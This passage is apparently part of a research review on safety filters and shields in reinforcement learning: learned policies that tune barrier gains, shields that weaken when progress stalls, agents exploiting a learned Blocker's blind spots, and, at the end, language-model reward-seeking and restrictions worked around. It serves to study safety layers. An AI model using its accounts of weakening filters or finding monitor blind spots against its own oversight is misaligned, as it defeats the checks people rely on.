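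A filter is infeasible when no available command satisfies its rule. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists infeasibility as an open problem for filters of this kind, along with deadlock, in which the filter keeps the robot safe but the robot never reaches its goal.

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) optimised alpha together with the task controller and required only that alpha be positive. The objective they minimised measures how far the system stays from its target and has no term for safety. They wanted to stop filters from trapping a system short of its goal, and in their simulations the optimised controllers could remove such traps. Any positive alpha is safe in their setting because they put no limit on the control input, so the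 filter can always find a safe command. A car's brakes are limited, and nothing in their objective would keep alpha below 0.71.

### A policy that turns alpha up and down

In *Soft Actor-Critic-based Control Barrier Adaptation for Robust Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Mohammad and Bezzo (2025) trained a policy to adjust alpha on robots that cross cluttered spaces without a map. A conventional planner draws the route and a conventional controller follows it. The learned policy controls only alpha, so it cannot choose a shortcut as the delivery robot's planner can, but it can let the controller follow a planned shortcut more closely.

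At each control step, the policy receives the robot's heading and speed, the controller's proposed command, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, the robot's progress along the route, and the current values of alpha and $h$. It outputs the rate at which alpha should change. Mohammad and Bezzo trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also encourages some randomness in the policy's actions. Their reward is a weighted sum of five terms. The first rewards distance from the nearest obstacle and becomes a large penalty if the robot collides. The second rewards progress along the route, because otherwise the robot could collect reward by standing still in a safe spot. The other three penalise abrupt changes in alpha, values of alpha outside an interval set by the user, and violations of the barrier rule.

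The penalty for violations may not work entirely as intended, because raising alpha loosens the rule. A car moving at 8 m/s, 10 m from the wall, breaks the rule when alpha is 0.5 but obeys it when alpha is 1. To the extent that the penalty measures violations of the rule rather than $h$ itself, the policy can reduce the penalty by raising alpha, much as a planner can reduce a penalty on corrections by weakening the layer that makes them. The distance term, the collision penalty and the interval all counteract this.

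Mohammad and Bezzo chose the interval by trial and say its limits keep alpha from growing without bound. With a model predictive controller, which plans 15 steps ahead and replans at every step, alpha could range from 0.025 to 0.5. The robot was too cautious at the lower end, while at the upper end the filter barely changed the commands but still improved safety. With a simpler controller that reacts only to the current tracking error, the interval was 1.5 to 8. Each run started at the upper, more permissive end.

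The policy's training used 40 simulated worlds from BARN, a benchmark of cluttered obstacle courses. The tests used 50 others, with five runs in each. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Safety filter | Predictive controller | Simple controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 65% |
| Fixed alpha | 78% | 68% |
| Learned alpha | 98% | 72% |

With the predictive controller, the learned policy did at least as well as the fixed setting in every test world. The fixed alpha was 0.5, the most permissive value the policy could choose, so the policy can only have gained its advantage by tightening the filter at the right moments. In one world, the fixed filter let the robot get too close to the obstacles in a narrow channel, and it crashed while trying to turn away. The learned policy lowered alpha as the robot reached the channel's entrance, which steered it into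 another corridor, and then raised alpha again so that the robot could make progress.

With the simple controller, the fixed alpha was 4, the best value Mohammad and Bezzo had found, and the learned policy improved on it by only 4 percentage points. That is about 10 runs in 250 and could easily be chance. They attribute the smaller improvement to the filter considering only the nearest obstacle at the current moment. A well-chosen fixed alpha may also leave less room for improvement. They don't report collisions separately from other failures, so it is unclear whether the learned policy prevented crashes or mostly got robots unstuck.

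The interval limits how weak the filter can get, but it includes settings that are unsafe in some situations. With alpha fixed at 0.5, which is inside the interval, the robot failed in 22% of runs, sometimes by crashing. A policy that learned to hold alpha at 0.5 would do no better, so the robot still depends on the policy to choose a safe setting in those situations. Mohammad and Bezzo did not train a policy without the interval, so the interval's effect on what the policy learns is unknown.

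The policy also ran on two real robots, a wheeled one and Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, without retraining. Both reached their goals in a cluttered room and a narrow office corridor. The same robots crashed without a filter.

### One alpha for each side of a corridor

A second system, from Mohammad and Bezzo's *Corridor-based Adaptive Control Barrier & Lyapunov Functions for Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025), uses a corridor of free space around the planned path instead of the distance to the nearest obstacle. Each side of the corridor has its own barrier function with its own alpha, and the policy adjusts both alphas.

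This reward puts more direct weight on speed, subtracting more the further the robot's progress along the path falls below the maximum rate. It also subtracts a large penalty if either barrier function becomes negative, and another whenever the controller fails to find a solution. Each alpha may range from 0.05 to 0.25. The reward subtracts a large fixed amount if an alpha leaves this interval, and inside the interval it subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the alpha's distance from the midpoint.

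That last penalty comes closest to a direct defence against a policy that drifts to the permissive end. The policy can still go there, but only if the gain in speed outweighs the cost. (The formula the paper gives for the middle is half the *difference* between the two limits, which is 0.10, whereas the true midpoint is 0.15. If the code uses the same formula, the penalty pulls alpha somewhat towards the strict side.)

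The robot reached its goal in 200 of 225 simulated runs, or 89%, compared with 172, or 76%, for the same controller without a barrier. Mohammad and Bezzo did not test a fixed alpha, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adjusting the gain and how much from having a barrier at all. They also did not train the policy without the interval or the pull towards the middle.

They trace all 25 failures to the way the system computes the corridor. On sharp turns the corridor's two sides could cross, which left the controller without a solution, and the robot collided. Alpha does not seem to have been at fault, but the failures show that a well-tuned gain cannot make up for a bad description of the surroundings.

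One of their example runs shows a good reason to weaken a filter. As the robot rounded an obstacle, the policy raised alpha for the opposite side of the corridor, which let the robot move closer to that side and further from the obstacle. Both barrier functions stayed positive throughout. An observer who saw only the rise in alpha might have mistaken it for a bypass.

### Testing an alpha before using it

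In both systems, the policy changes alpha and the filter uses the new value straight away. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, object to this kind of design because a network can be overconfident in situations that were rare in its training, and a bad alpha directly changes which commands the filter allows. In their system, networks assess candidate values of alpha rather than proposing them. Each update has five steps:

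1. The system samples a batch of candidates near the current alpha and keeps those for which the robot's present state counts as safe.
2. Four networks predict how close the robot would come to breaking the barrier rule with each candidate over the next stretch of time, and how long it would spend moving very slowly.
3. The system rejects a candidate if the four networks disagree too much, which suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.
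4. It also rejects a candidate if the predicted risk is too high. For this test it averages the worst 1% of predicted outcomes and uses the most pessimistic of the four networks.
5. From the remaining candidates, it applies the one with the least predicted slow time.

Some robots need two barrier parameters instead of one, and the system then tests them as a pair.

No policy here learns from a reward that trades safety against speed. Candidates are compared on speed only after they pass both tests, which removes most of the incentive to weaken the filter. However, permissive values tend to make the robot faster, so choosing the fastest candidate that passes could favour those whose risk the networks have underestimated.

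Kim and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe indefinitely if each chosen alpha is actually safe over its prediction period and the next update comes before that period ends. But the networks only estimate whether an alpha is safe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees for the learned tests concern the networks' predictions and don't ensure that a usable alpha will exist at the next update. If every candidate fails, the system gradually lowers alpha, which they say carries no safety guarantee. A stricter limit can come too late, as it does for the car doing 20 m/s.

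The disagreement test has its own statistical guarantee against false alarms. Kim and colleagues calibrated the test on 200,000 simulated trajectories per robot so that it accepts at least 95% of trajectories like those. The guarantee does not limit how often the test accepts unfamiliar situations, which is the more dangerous error. This error matters in practice because agents have exploited safety filters whose models fail in new states.

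The main experiments simulated four robots with limited motors or brakes, each in 1,000 runs among 24 to 60 obstacles. Kim and colleagues compared their system with a very low fixed alpha, a high fixed alpha, and BarrierNet, an earlier network that sets its filter's parameters directly, without such tests. Each cell below gives, in order, the percentages of runs that reached the goal, that ended in a collision, and that ended because the filter or controller had no solution. The rest ran out of time.

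| Robot | Low fixed alpha | High fixed alpha | BarrierNet | Tested alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 22.7 / 42.9 / 20.1 | 16.7 / 0.3 / 82.5 | 15.1 / 65.9 / 6.7 | 93.6 / 0 / 0 |
| Drone in two dimensions | 0 / 2.6 / 96.5 | 1.6 / 1.3 / 37.5 | 0 / 4.4 / 95.6 | 96.7 / 0 / 0 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 14.7 / 0 / 81.2 | 46.4 / 0 / 46.7 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 99.7 / 0 / 0.3 |
| Car | 3.6 / 93.0 / 3.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 1.0 / 98.5 / 0.5 | 93.4 / 0 / 0.6 |

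The high fixed alpha caused few collisions, but this doesn't show that it is safe, because each run ended as soon as no available command satisfied the rule. A real robot in that position would have kept moving. The low fixed alpha, the strictest setting, also did badly, probably because it allows almost no approach. At 10 m from an obstacle, an alpha of 0.01 limits the approach to 0.1 m/s, and a robot already moving faster than that may be unable to slow down in time.

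No run with the tested alpha ended in a collision, which is a strong result for the whole system, but the comparisons are weaker evidence of what produced it. The fixed values were 0.01 and 0.35 for the wheeled robot and 0.01 and 0.99 for the drones, and a value in between might have done much better. The fixed settings also mostly ran in a different type of controller. BarrierNet considers only the five nearest obstacles, and its training ignored the hard limits on the robot's commands, so its failures may not be due to the missing tests. Kim and colleagues never ran their own system without the two tests. When they replaced the part that encodes the obstacles with a simpler one, success fell from 99.7% to 94.6% on the three-dimensional drone and hardly at all elsewhere.

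They also simulated an aircraft that arrives at 20 m/s and has to slow to a hover and land among obstacles. Their system kept its barrier parameters low while the aircraft was fast and raised them as it slowed. It landed in about 10 seconds. With low fixed values the landing took 13.5 seconds, and high fixed values led to a crash. As with the car, a setting that is dangerous at high speed can be fine at low speed.

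### Adjustable thresholds in probabilistic shields

A probabilistic shield also has an adjustable threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) defines each action's risk as the lowest probability of disaster the agent can still achieve after taking it. If the safest available action has risk $p^*$, the shield allows an action with risk $p$ when $\delta p \le p^*$. At a threshold $\delta$ of 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it allows every action, so lowering $\delta$ weakens the shield.

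Because this threshold is relative, the shield allows more risk as the situation gets worse. At a $\delta$ of 0.5, it allows twice the lowest available risk, which is 2% when the safest action has a 1% risk and 40% when it has a 20% risk. Pranger and Könighofer instead set an absolute threshold. If no action meets it, their shield allows only the least risky ones, so the threshold makes no difference in the worst situations.

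Either threshold is easy to change while the agent is running, because the shield looks up stored risks and only has to compare them with the new value. Jansen and colleagues use this for what they call iterative weakening. When the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers $\delta$ a little to allow more actions, then restores the old value once progress resumes.

A fixed rule sets the threshold here, but the agent's behaviour triggers the rule. Without write access to $\delta$, an agent could in principle learn to stall until the shield weakens, take a risky shortcut, and carry on with the shield back at full strength. Jansen and colleagues did not test for this, and their learner would have had difficulty discovering it. It received a few simple features, such as the distance to the next target and whether a collision was imminent, but not the shield's current setting. It also lost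 a point for every step, which discouraged stalling.

They tested the shield, with weakening switched on, in the arcade game Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games, compared with 4% without a shield. With three ghosts in a larger maze, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without. With four ghosts in the largest maze, it never won with or without the shield, but the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The agent loses when a ghost catches it, so even in the small maze it was caught in about one game in six. In a simulated warehouse, a shield at the eight busiest crossings raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. None of these experiments compared a shield that weakens with one that doesn't, so they don't show whether the weakening helped or harmed.

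Even a fixed threshold can allow more danger than it seems to, because the calculated risk of an action assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad but permitted choices can lead to disaster with high probability. Rewarding a learner for speed encourages it to take as much risk as the threshold permits at every step.

Pranger and Könighofer compared two absolute limits, 0.01 and 0.001, in the slippery world with lava. Agents trained with either limit learned quickly and seldom fell into the lava. Unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but kept falling in throughout training.

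### Does alpha drift towards the permissive end?

Mohammad and Bezzo's policies are the clearest cases here of a learner that is rewarded for progress and sets its own safety gain, alpha. In neither paper do they test whether the policy drifts towards the permissive end of alpha's interval. They plot alpha only for individual example runs, in which it moves in both directions. Kim and colleagues also show only example runs, and their selection step differs from a policy trained on reward. Neither Jansen and colleagues nor Pranger and Könighofer let a learner set the threshold.

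Training should put some upward pressure on alpha, because both of Mohammad and Bezzo's rewards favor progress, and a higher alpha allows faster progress whenever the filter is restricting the robot. But collisions were heavily penalized and probably common enough in training for the policy to learn from them, which should limit that pressure. In the first system, the policy beat a filter fixed at the permissive end by 20 percentage points, so it cannot simply have kept alpha there. That is indirect evidence against drift, but only for one set of reward weights and one kind of obstacle course. A policy trained with more weight on speed, or in worlds where crashes are rare, might behave differently.

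A direct test would be to train the same policy several times, raising the upper limit on alpha each time, and check whether alpha rises with it. The test would also have to measure danger separately, because a high alpha can be the right choice for a slow robot near a wall. For the car, that means recording how often the deceleration it needs, $\alpha^2 d$, exceeds what its brakes can deliver, and both values are already available in a simulator.

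## Agents that found the blind spots of a fixed safety layer

In the robots just described, a learned policy changed the safety layer's gain. An agent that can't change any setting may still get past the layer through context, by reaching situations that the layer misjudges. Sometimes the agent learns to go there because behaviour that the layer blocks everywhere else earns reward in the blind spot. We can call this a search, even if the agent doesn't know it is searching. In other cases, learning changes the agent's behaviour for unrelated reasons, and the agent ends up in situations that the layer's data never included, which engineers call distribution shift.

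An agent that depends on the layer, like the drone that flew badly once its filter was off, has a separate problem. The layer still works, but if it fails, the agent's own learned behavior offers little protection.

### A Blocker trained on human interventions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early and clear case of an agent searching for a safety layer's blind spots. The researchers wanted the agent to learn Atari video games without ever taking an action that a human overseer considered catastrophic. For the first four and a half hours, one of them watched a slowed-down game frame by frame. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers used these decisions to train the Blocker, a neural network that estimates from the screen and the proposed action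 whether a human would intervene. They set its threshold with the aim of missing no catastrophes, accepting some false alarms. The Blocker then replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

In *Road Runner*, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. Saunders and colleagues counted every death on the first level as a catastrophe. Learning agents have a reason to die there, because dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where they can score more than on the harder second level. A Blocker that stopped every death would prevent this. If it missed some kinds of death, the agent could still use those to repeat part of the level, without receiving the penalty.

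An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed there because this position looks different from the rest of the game. They describe the agent as "performing a random search for adversarial examples", meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The agent learned by a policy gradient method, and Langlois and Everitt's proofs about overrides don't cover this family of algorithms.

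The death rate had also spiked a few times before the agent found the corner, so the Blocker was already missing some deaths. Reward fell during those spikes, but dying in the corner increased it. This difference helps distinguish a search for blind spots from an accident, because training will reinforce whatever causes a layer's failures if they come with higher reward.

The researchers repaired the Blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames and then retraining it. The average death rate fell from 20 per 10,000 frames to 1, compared with 50 without oversight. The success of such a quick repair suggests that ordinary labelling mistakes caused much of the problem. But the researchers could make the repair only after the Blocker had failed, and the retrained Blocker still did not prevent every death. In preliminary runs, the agent had found different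 blind spots in an even earlier version.

### Why the Blocker held in Pong

The same method worked in the table-tennis game *Pong*, where Saunders and colleagues declared the bottom of the screen off limits to the agent's paddle. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter this zone, whether by the agent it had trained with, by agents with other architectures and another learning algorithm, or by a "catastrophe loving" agent that had learned in a modified game to seek out the zone.

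*Pong* was an easier test in two ways. The danger depends only on the paddle's visible height, so 120 labelled examples were enough to teach the Blocker to recognise it. Ordinary *Pong* also offers no bonus for entering the zone, so an agent that got past the Blocker would have gained nothing. The catastrophe-loving agent tried to enter out of habit, which showed that the Blocker could withstand persistent attempts. It is less clear whether the Blocker would have withstood an agent that kept earning reward for getting through.

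Collecting those 120 examples took about four hours, because a new agent makes mistakes often. One observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A Blocker that learns from an agent's mistakes therefore gets most of its examples early in training. The trick in *Road Runner* appeared late in training, after labelling had stopped.

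### A margin that covered 3% of cases

A safety layer can also fail when the agent gets no reward for making it fail. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron investigated why their filter's safety margin suited some trained policies much better than others.

The filter uses a learned model to predict the barrier function one step ahead, and it requires the prediction to clear the safety limit by a margin. Suppose the model predicts that a drone will be 0.50 m above its minimum altitude, and the margin is 0.05 m. If the drone ends up at 0.47 m, the margin has covered the error. If it ends up at 0.40 m, the margin was too small. Coverage is the share of steps on which the margin is at least as large as the error. (It counts errors in both directions, although only overestimates of safety are dangerous.)

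Kushwaha and Biron set the margin to cover 95% of the errors in data from one policy, and the margin covered 94 to 96% on new flights by that policy. On policies trained by reinforcement learning, coverage fell as low as 3% for quadrotors (four-rotor drones). Median coverage was 31% in one task, following a three-dimensional path.

The fault came from the data, which were collected by an already trained policy flying the drone with very little random noise added to its commands. Only about 3% of the variation in the commands was therefore independent of what the drone was doing. If a pilot adds thrust whenever the drone sinks, thrust and sinking occur together in the data, and the effect of thrust alone is hard to estimate. In the three-dimensional case, the model's estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so one had the wrong sign. The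 model still predicted well as long as the drone flew the way it had in the data.

To remedy this, Kushwaha and Biron collected data with much more random variation in the commands, which raised median coverage on trained policies to between 88 and 96% on the quadrotor tasks. Coverage reached only 64% and 53% on two simulated running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah. They take this as a sign that the model can't capture the contact between feet and ground. They also tried keeping the poor model and recalculating the margin for a new policy. This restored coverage, but the margins became 5 to 13 times as large, and the motors had too little power left to satisfy the altitude rule reliably.

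All of this happened without any policy having to look for the model's errors. On two of the quadrotor tasks, coverage was lower for policies whose actions were further from those in the original data (rank correlations of −0.90 and −0.80). A policy that learns to fly better will usually fly differently, and this difference was enough to take the filter outside the range where its model worked.

A filter that learns to rate actions directly can also make errors if its training data come from the wrong policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a network that learns how safe actions are from data collected by a cautious safety policy. For a robot that handles a bag, this policy may never grasp the bag. In use, the network has to rate a task policy that drags the bag along the table, an action that is probably missing from its training data.

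Theory suggests that such weak spots are nearly always present. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when their true order is the reverse. The paper proves that when the set of policies is rich enough to include all small variations on some policy, a model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy correctly or ranks them all as equal. A model therefore can't treat just a few different policies as equally good without also reversing some pair. If the ranking is by safety, an exploitable model will rank at least one policy above a safer one. The proof doesn't show how easily training would find such a pair, or how much more dangerous the higher-ranked policy would be.

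### When poor coverage does harm

Low coverage matters only when the robot is close to a limit. An error of 10 cm is harmless to a drone flying two metres above its minimum altitude. On the quadrotor tasks, the drones were close enough to a limit for the margin to matter in at most 3% of steps. Kushwaha and Biron could remove the margin without making the drones unsafe.

The running robots were often close to their speed limit, Walker on 69% of steps and HalfCheetah on 99%. Their reward favours speed, so a good policy runs at the limit, where any overestimate of safety can become a violation. With the margin fixed at its original value, Walker broke the limit on 31.9% of steps and HalfCheetah on 72.3%, even though the filter was running throughout.

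It is hard to say whether the policies learned to seek out the filter's errors. Reward certainly pushed them to the limit. Once there, a policy that happened to trigger an overestimate could run faster and earn more reward, so training may have reinforced behavior that triggered the errors. But a filter with a poor model would let a fast-running policy through even without that reinforcement, and the study did not try to separate the two explanations.

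Adjusting the margin during training according to the model's recent errors, much as Huriot and colleagues' filter does, reduced violations sharply, to 2.4% of steps for Walker and almost none for HalfCheetah. But even rare violations add up over an episode. In later tests with the margin frozen, 80% of Walker episodes and 28% of HalfCheetah episodes still contained at least one.

Kushwaha and Biron therefore recommend testing the filter together with the finished policy. They freeze the policy, choose a list of margins in advance, and run 300 fresh episodes with each in turn. A margin passes if at most 8 of the 300 episodes are unsafe, which supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the true unsafe rate is no more than 5%. All 20 policies for the running robots passed with at least one margin, but the Walker policies had to move so slowly that their average return fell from 2,546 to 318.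 The result applies only to the policy tested, so a policy that keeps learning has to be tested again.

### Agents that need their shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well agents behave after their shield is removed. The agents played a two-player version of *Snake*, in which a player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. Cutting off the opponent requires getting dangerously close to it, and the reward encouraged this by giving 100 points for a win and minus 100 for a loss.

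Some agents trained without a shield. Others trained with a shield that blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of a collision in the next few steps. A third group trained with an "informed" shield, which also subtracted 100 points for every blocked move and had a risk limit of either 1% or 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield set to the 1% limit.

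| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well and none lost a game through a collision. Without it, the agents that had trained with a shield won fewer games and collided more often than the one that had not. The shield had prevented the losses that would have taught them to avoid collisions, and the penalties for blocked moves only partly made up for this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalties apply to moves that might lead to a collision later, which makes the actual danger harder to identify.

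None of these agents got past its shield, but their dependence on it makes every other failure worse. When a planner reaches a blind spot, whether by search or by accident, it is more likely to be proposing something dangerous if it relies on its safety layer.

Training with a safety layer doesn't always make an agent dependent on it. Kushwaha and Biron trained quadrotor policies with the filter and a penalty for being corrected, which they had added to counter action aliasing. With the filter switched off, these policies were unsafe in at most 2.1% of episodes on average in any quadrotor task. In the hardest of those tasks, policies trained with neither filter nor penalty were unsafe in 39%. Unlike the unfiltered policies in *Snake*, these were not penalized for violations, so the filter's corrections were the only safety training that any of the quadrotor policies received. Policies trained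 the same way on the running robots were unsafe in at least 80% of episodes without the filter.

Even an agent that has learned to avoid a danger can forget. In *Pong*, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a fully trained agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone. It did so about once in a hundred episodes, and the probability it gave to the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both its learning and its random choices. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need its safety layer long after it seems to have learned to avoid the danger.

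### Shields that learn from the agent they guard

Designers can update a safety layer with the agent's own data if it goes out of date as the agent learns. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues built such a layer, called a shield, in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They assume that the designer knows which situations can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. The system counts the outcomes of actions while the agent learns, estimates a range for every probability, and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. If the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it.

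The cautious version worked well in some tasks. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky road that has a higher reward. Unshielded agents ended up with a policy that was unsafe in 40% of episodes, while shielded agents ended up with one that was always safe. In another task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, 99% of episodes were unsafe, compared with about 4% with one.

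However, the agent now influences what the shield learns. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, agents under the learned shield collected slightly more reward, and took slightly more risk, than agents under a shield calculated from the true probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent visits high-reward states more often, so the estimates for those states become more precise, which makes them look safer than rarely visited states. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the shield's limit was 5%. This was possible because the shield seldom found an action that met the limit, and when it finds none, it allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

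An agent can't make a dangerous action look safe just by repeating it, because the shield counts every accident. But it can leave the alternatives unexplored. A cautious shield treats those as dangerous, so it may rate a familiar but risky route as the safest available. Brorholt and colleagues think something like this happened with the aircraft, where the shield seems to have kept agents on an imperfect route they had found early. This didn't require the agents to manipulate the shield, because they were only pursuing reward and the shield learned from where they went. An optimistic shield carries the opposite risk, because it treats anything the agent hasn't tried as safe.

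The shield also needs some unshielded actions to learn from. On 5% of steps, the agent took a random action and the shield did not intervene. When the researchers restricted these random actions to ones the shield allowed, agents in two of the five tasks never found better routes, because the shield kept blocking the actions that would have shown those routes to be safe.

This shield never adapted how many steps ahead it looks. In the task with two roads, each road is 100 steps long. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead kept agents on the safe road. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, agents took the risky road and were unsafe in 40% of episodes, the same rate as with no shield. The shorter look-ahead evidently missed the danger at the fork, and the higher reward led agents to exploit this gap. Something similar happened in *Road Runner*, but the gap was much easier to find here because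 the agent had only two roads to choose from.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, also train the filter and the policy together, but take more care over the data. As a policy improves, its recent experience contains fewer dangerous moments, and a filter trained only on this experience could lose its ability to recognise danger. Their system therefore keeps old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations, trains the filter on random proposals as well as the policy's own, and sometimes lets a backup policy take over to produce different data. A simulated humanoid walking near a protected area it had to avoid reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. The walking policy's reward contained no term for safety, so training would have favoured exploiting any gap in the filter that raised the return. The high safety rate suggests that few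 such gaps remained, though the filter is a learned estimate with no formal guarantee.

### Policies that cooperate with their filter

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Turning Safety into Competence* that a policy trained inside a good filter learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that rarely need correcting. This is the most direct reply to the worry that training teaches a planner to get around its safety layer.

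They tested this with two four-legged robots on a small field, each trying to reach the other's goal line first. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. The researchers first trained the filter against a simulated adversary whose only aim was to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policies with the filter on and kept it on for the matches. For comparison, they trained policies with four common methods that teach safety and play at the same time, and tested each alone and with the same filter added after training.

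| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Budget for violations | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Budget with adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |
| Trained inside the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 90.0% |

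Adding the filter after training made the other policies safer but hardly better at the game. According to Wu and colleagues, these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, and the filter's constant corrections disrupted their play. The policies trained with the filter had learned to play within its limits. They were also harder to beat with a strategy targeted at them. The most successful opponent's win rate against them exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other policies.

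The results also indirectly test whether training inside the filter taught policies to find its gaps. If it had, those policies should have broken the rules more often than policies trained without the filter and given it afterwards. In this game, the two groups were about equally safe. In a second version, with one robot attacking and one defending, the policies trained inside the filter were clearly safer, staying within the rules in 87.9% of games compared with 69.1 to 76.6% for the others. Some of their remaining violations could still come from gaps they had learned to use, since the paper doesn't trace the causes.

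A real robot then played the attacking and defending game against a person, with ten rounds in each role. As attacker, it succeeded in seven rounds and stayed safe in eight, compared with five and six for the best of the other methods. As defender, it succeeded in seven and stayed safe in nine, compared with six and eight. These differences are small for ten rounds, but the person moved in ways the robot had not encountered in training.

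To support the approach, Wu and colleagues extend the perfect-filter theorem of Oh and colleagues to two competing players. Their proof assumes a filter that never makes a mistake, but their own filter made some, as the violations show. They leave the theory of imperfect filters for future work.

After the first few hours, the *Road Runner* agent also trained under its Blocker and learned to get past it, so training inside a safety layer is not enough to make an agent cooperate with it. Dying earned the *Road Runner* agent more points, whereas a robot that fell or collided lost the game and so had little to gain from a gap in its filter. The robots' filter had also learned from an adversary that spent its whole training looking for ways to make them fail, while the Blocker had learned from only a few hours of a beginner's mistakes. Wu and colleagues did not test their filter with a reward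 that favoured violations, so either difference could explain why their policies cooperated.

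## Language models: reward seeking and restrictions worked around

The robots and game-playing agents described so far learned about their safety layers only from experience, but a language model can also read about them. Many current AI agents are language models that write code, run commands and visit websites, and the text they learn from includes a lot about how people train and monitor AI systems. Such an agent might work out that a weaker safety layer would help it, even if it has never tried one.

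### Classifiers, permission settings and sandboxes

Engineers put several kinds of safety layer around these agents. A classifier is a separate model that reads the agent's inputs or outputs and estimates how likely they are to be harmful. Permission settings determine which tools, files and websites the agent may use. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

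The classifier is closest to the detectors and filters of the earlier sections. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) describes a system that replaces an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a refusal whenever $t(x,y) \ge \tau$, where $t$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe and $\tau$ is the threshold. Gain has little separate meaning because the filter either withholds an answer or doesn't.

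Context matters more than it does for a robot, because a language model writes the very text that the classifier reads.

Permission settings and sandboxes fit the analogy less well. A rule that permits some websites and forbids others has no danger signal and no strength that could be gradually reduced. An agent that added a website to its own permitted list would be removing part of the layer rather than making it less sensitive. Context still applies, because a rule that forbids one route to a file doesn't block another route that its author overlooked.

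In none of the findings below did a model change the threshold, gain or permissions of its own safety layer. The experiments on reward seeking measure a motive that could lead a model to do so. Anthropic's incident report describes models that got past restrictions, and Ball and Haupt trained models around a fixed classifier.

### Does the model follow its grader?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores its outputs, for example by running tests on its code. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second tendency reward-seeking.

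Reward seeking differs from reward hacking, which is defined by the action and not the reasoning behind it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a set of tests but doesn't because a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking without reward hacking. The agent that died on purpose in *Road Runner* was reward hacking without reward seeking, since it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking agent with access to its own safety settings might likewise leave them alone as long as it expected somebody to check.

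Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so they gave the model no behaviour to imitate.

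The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

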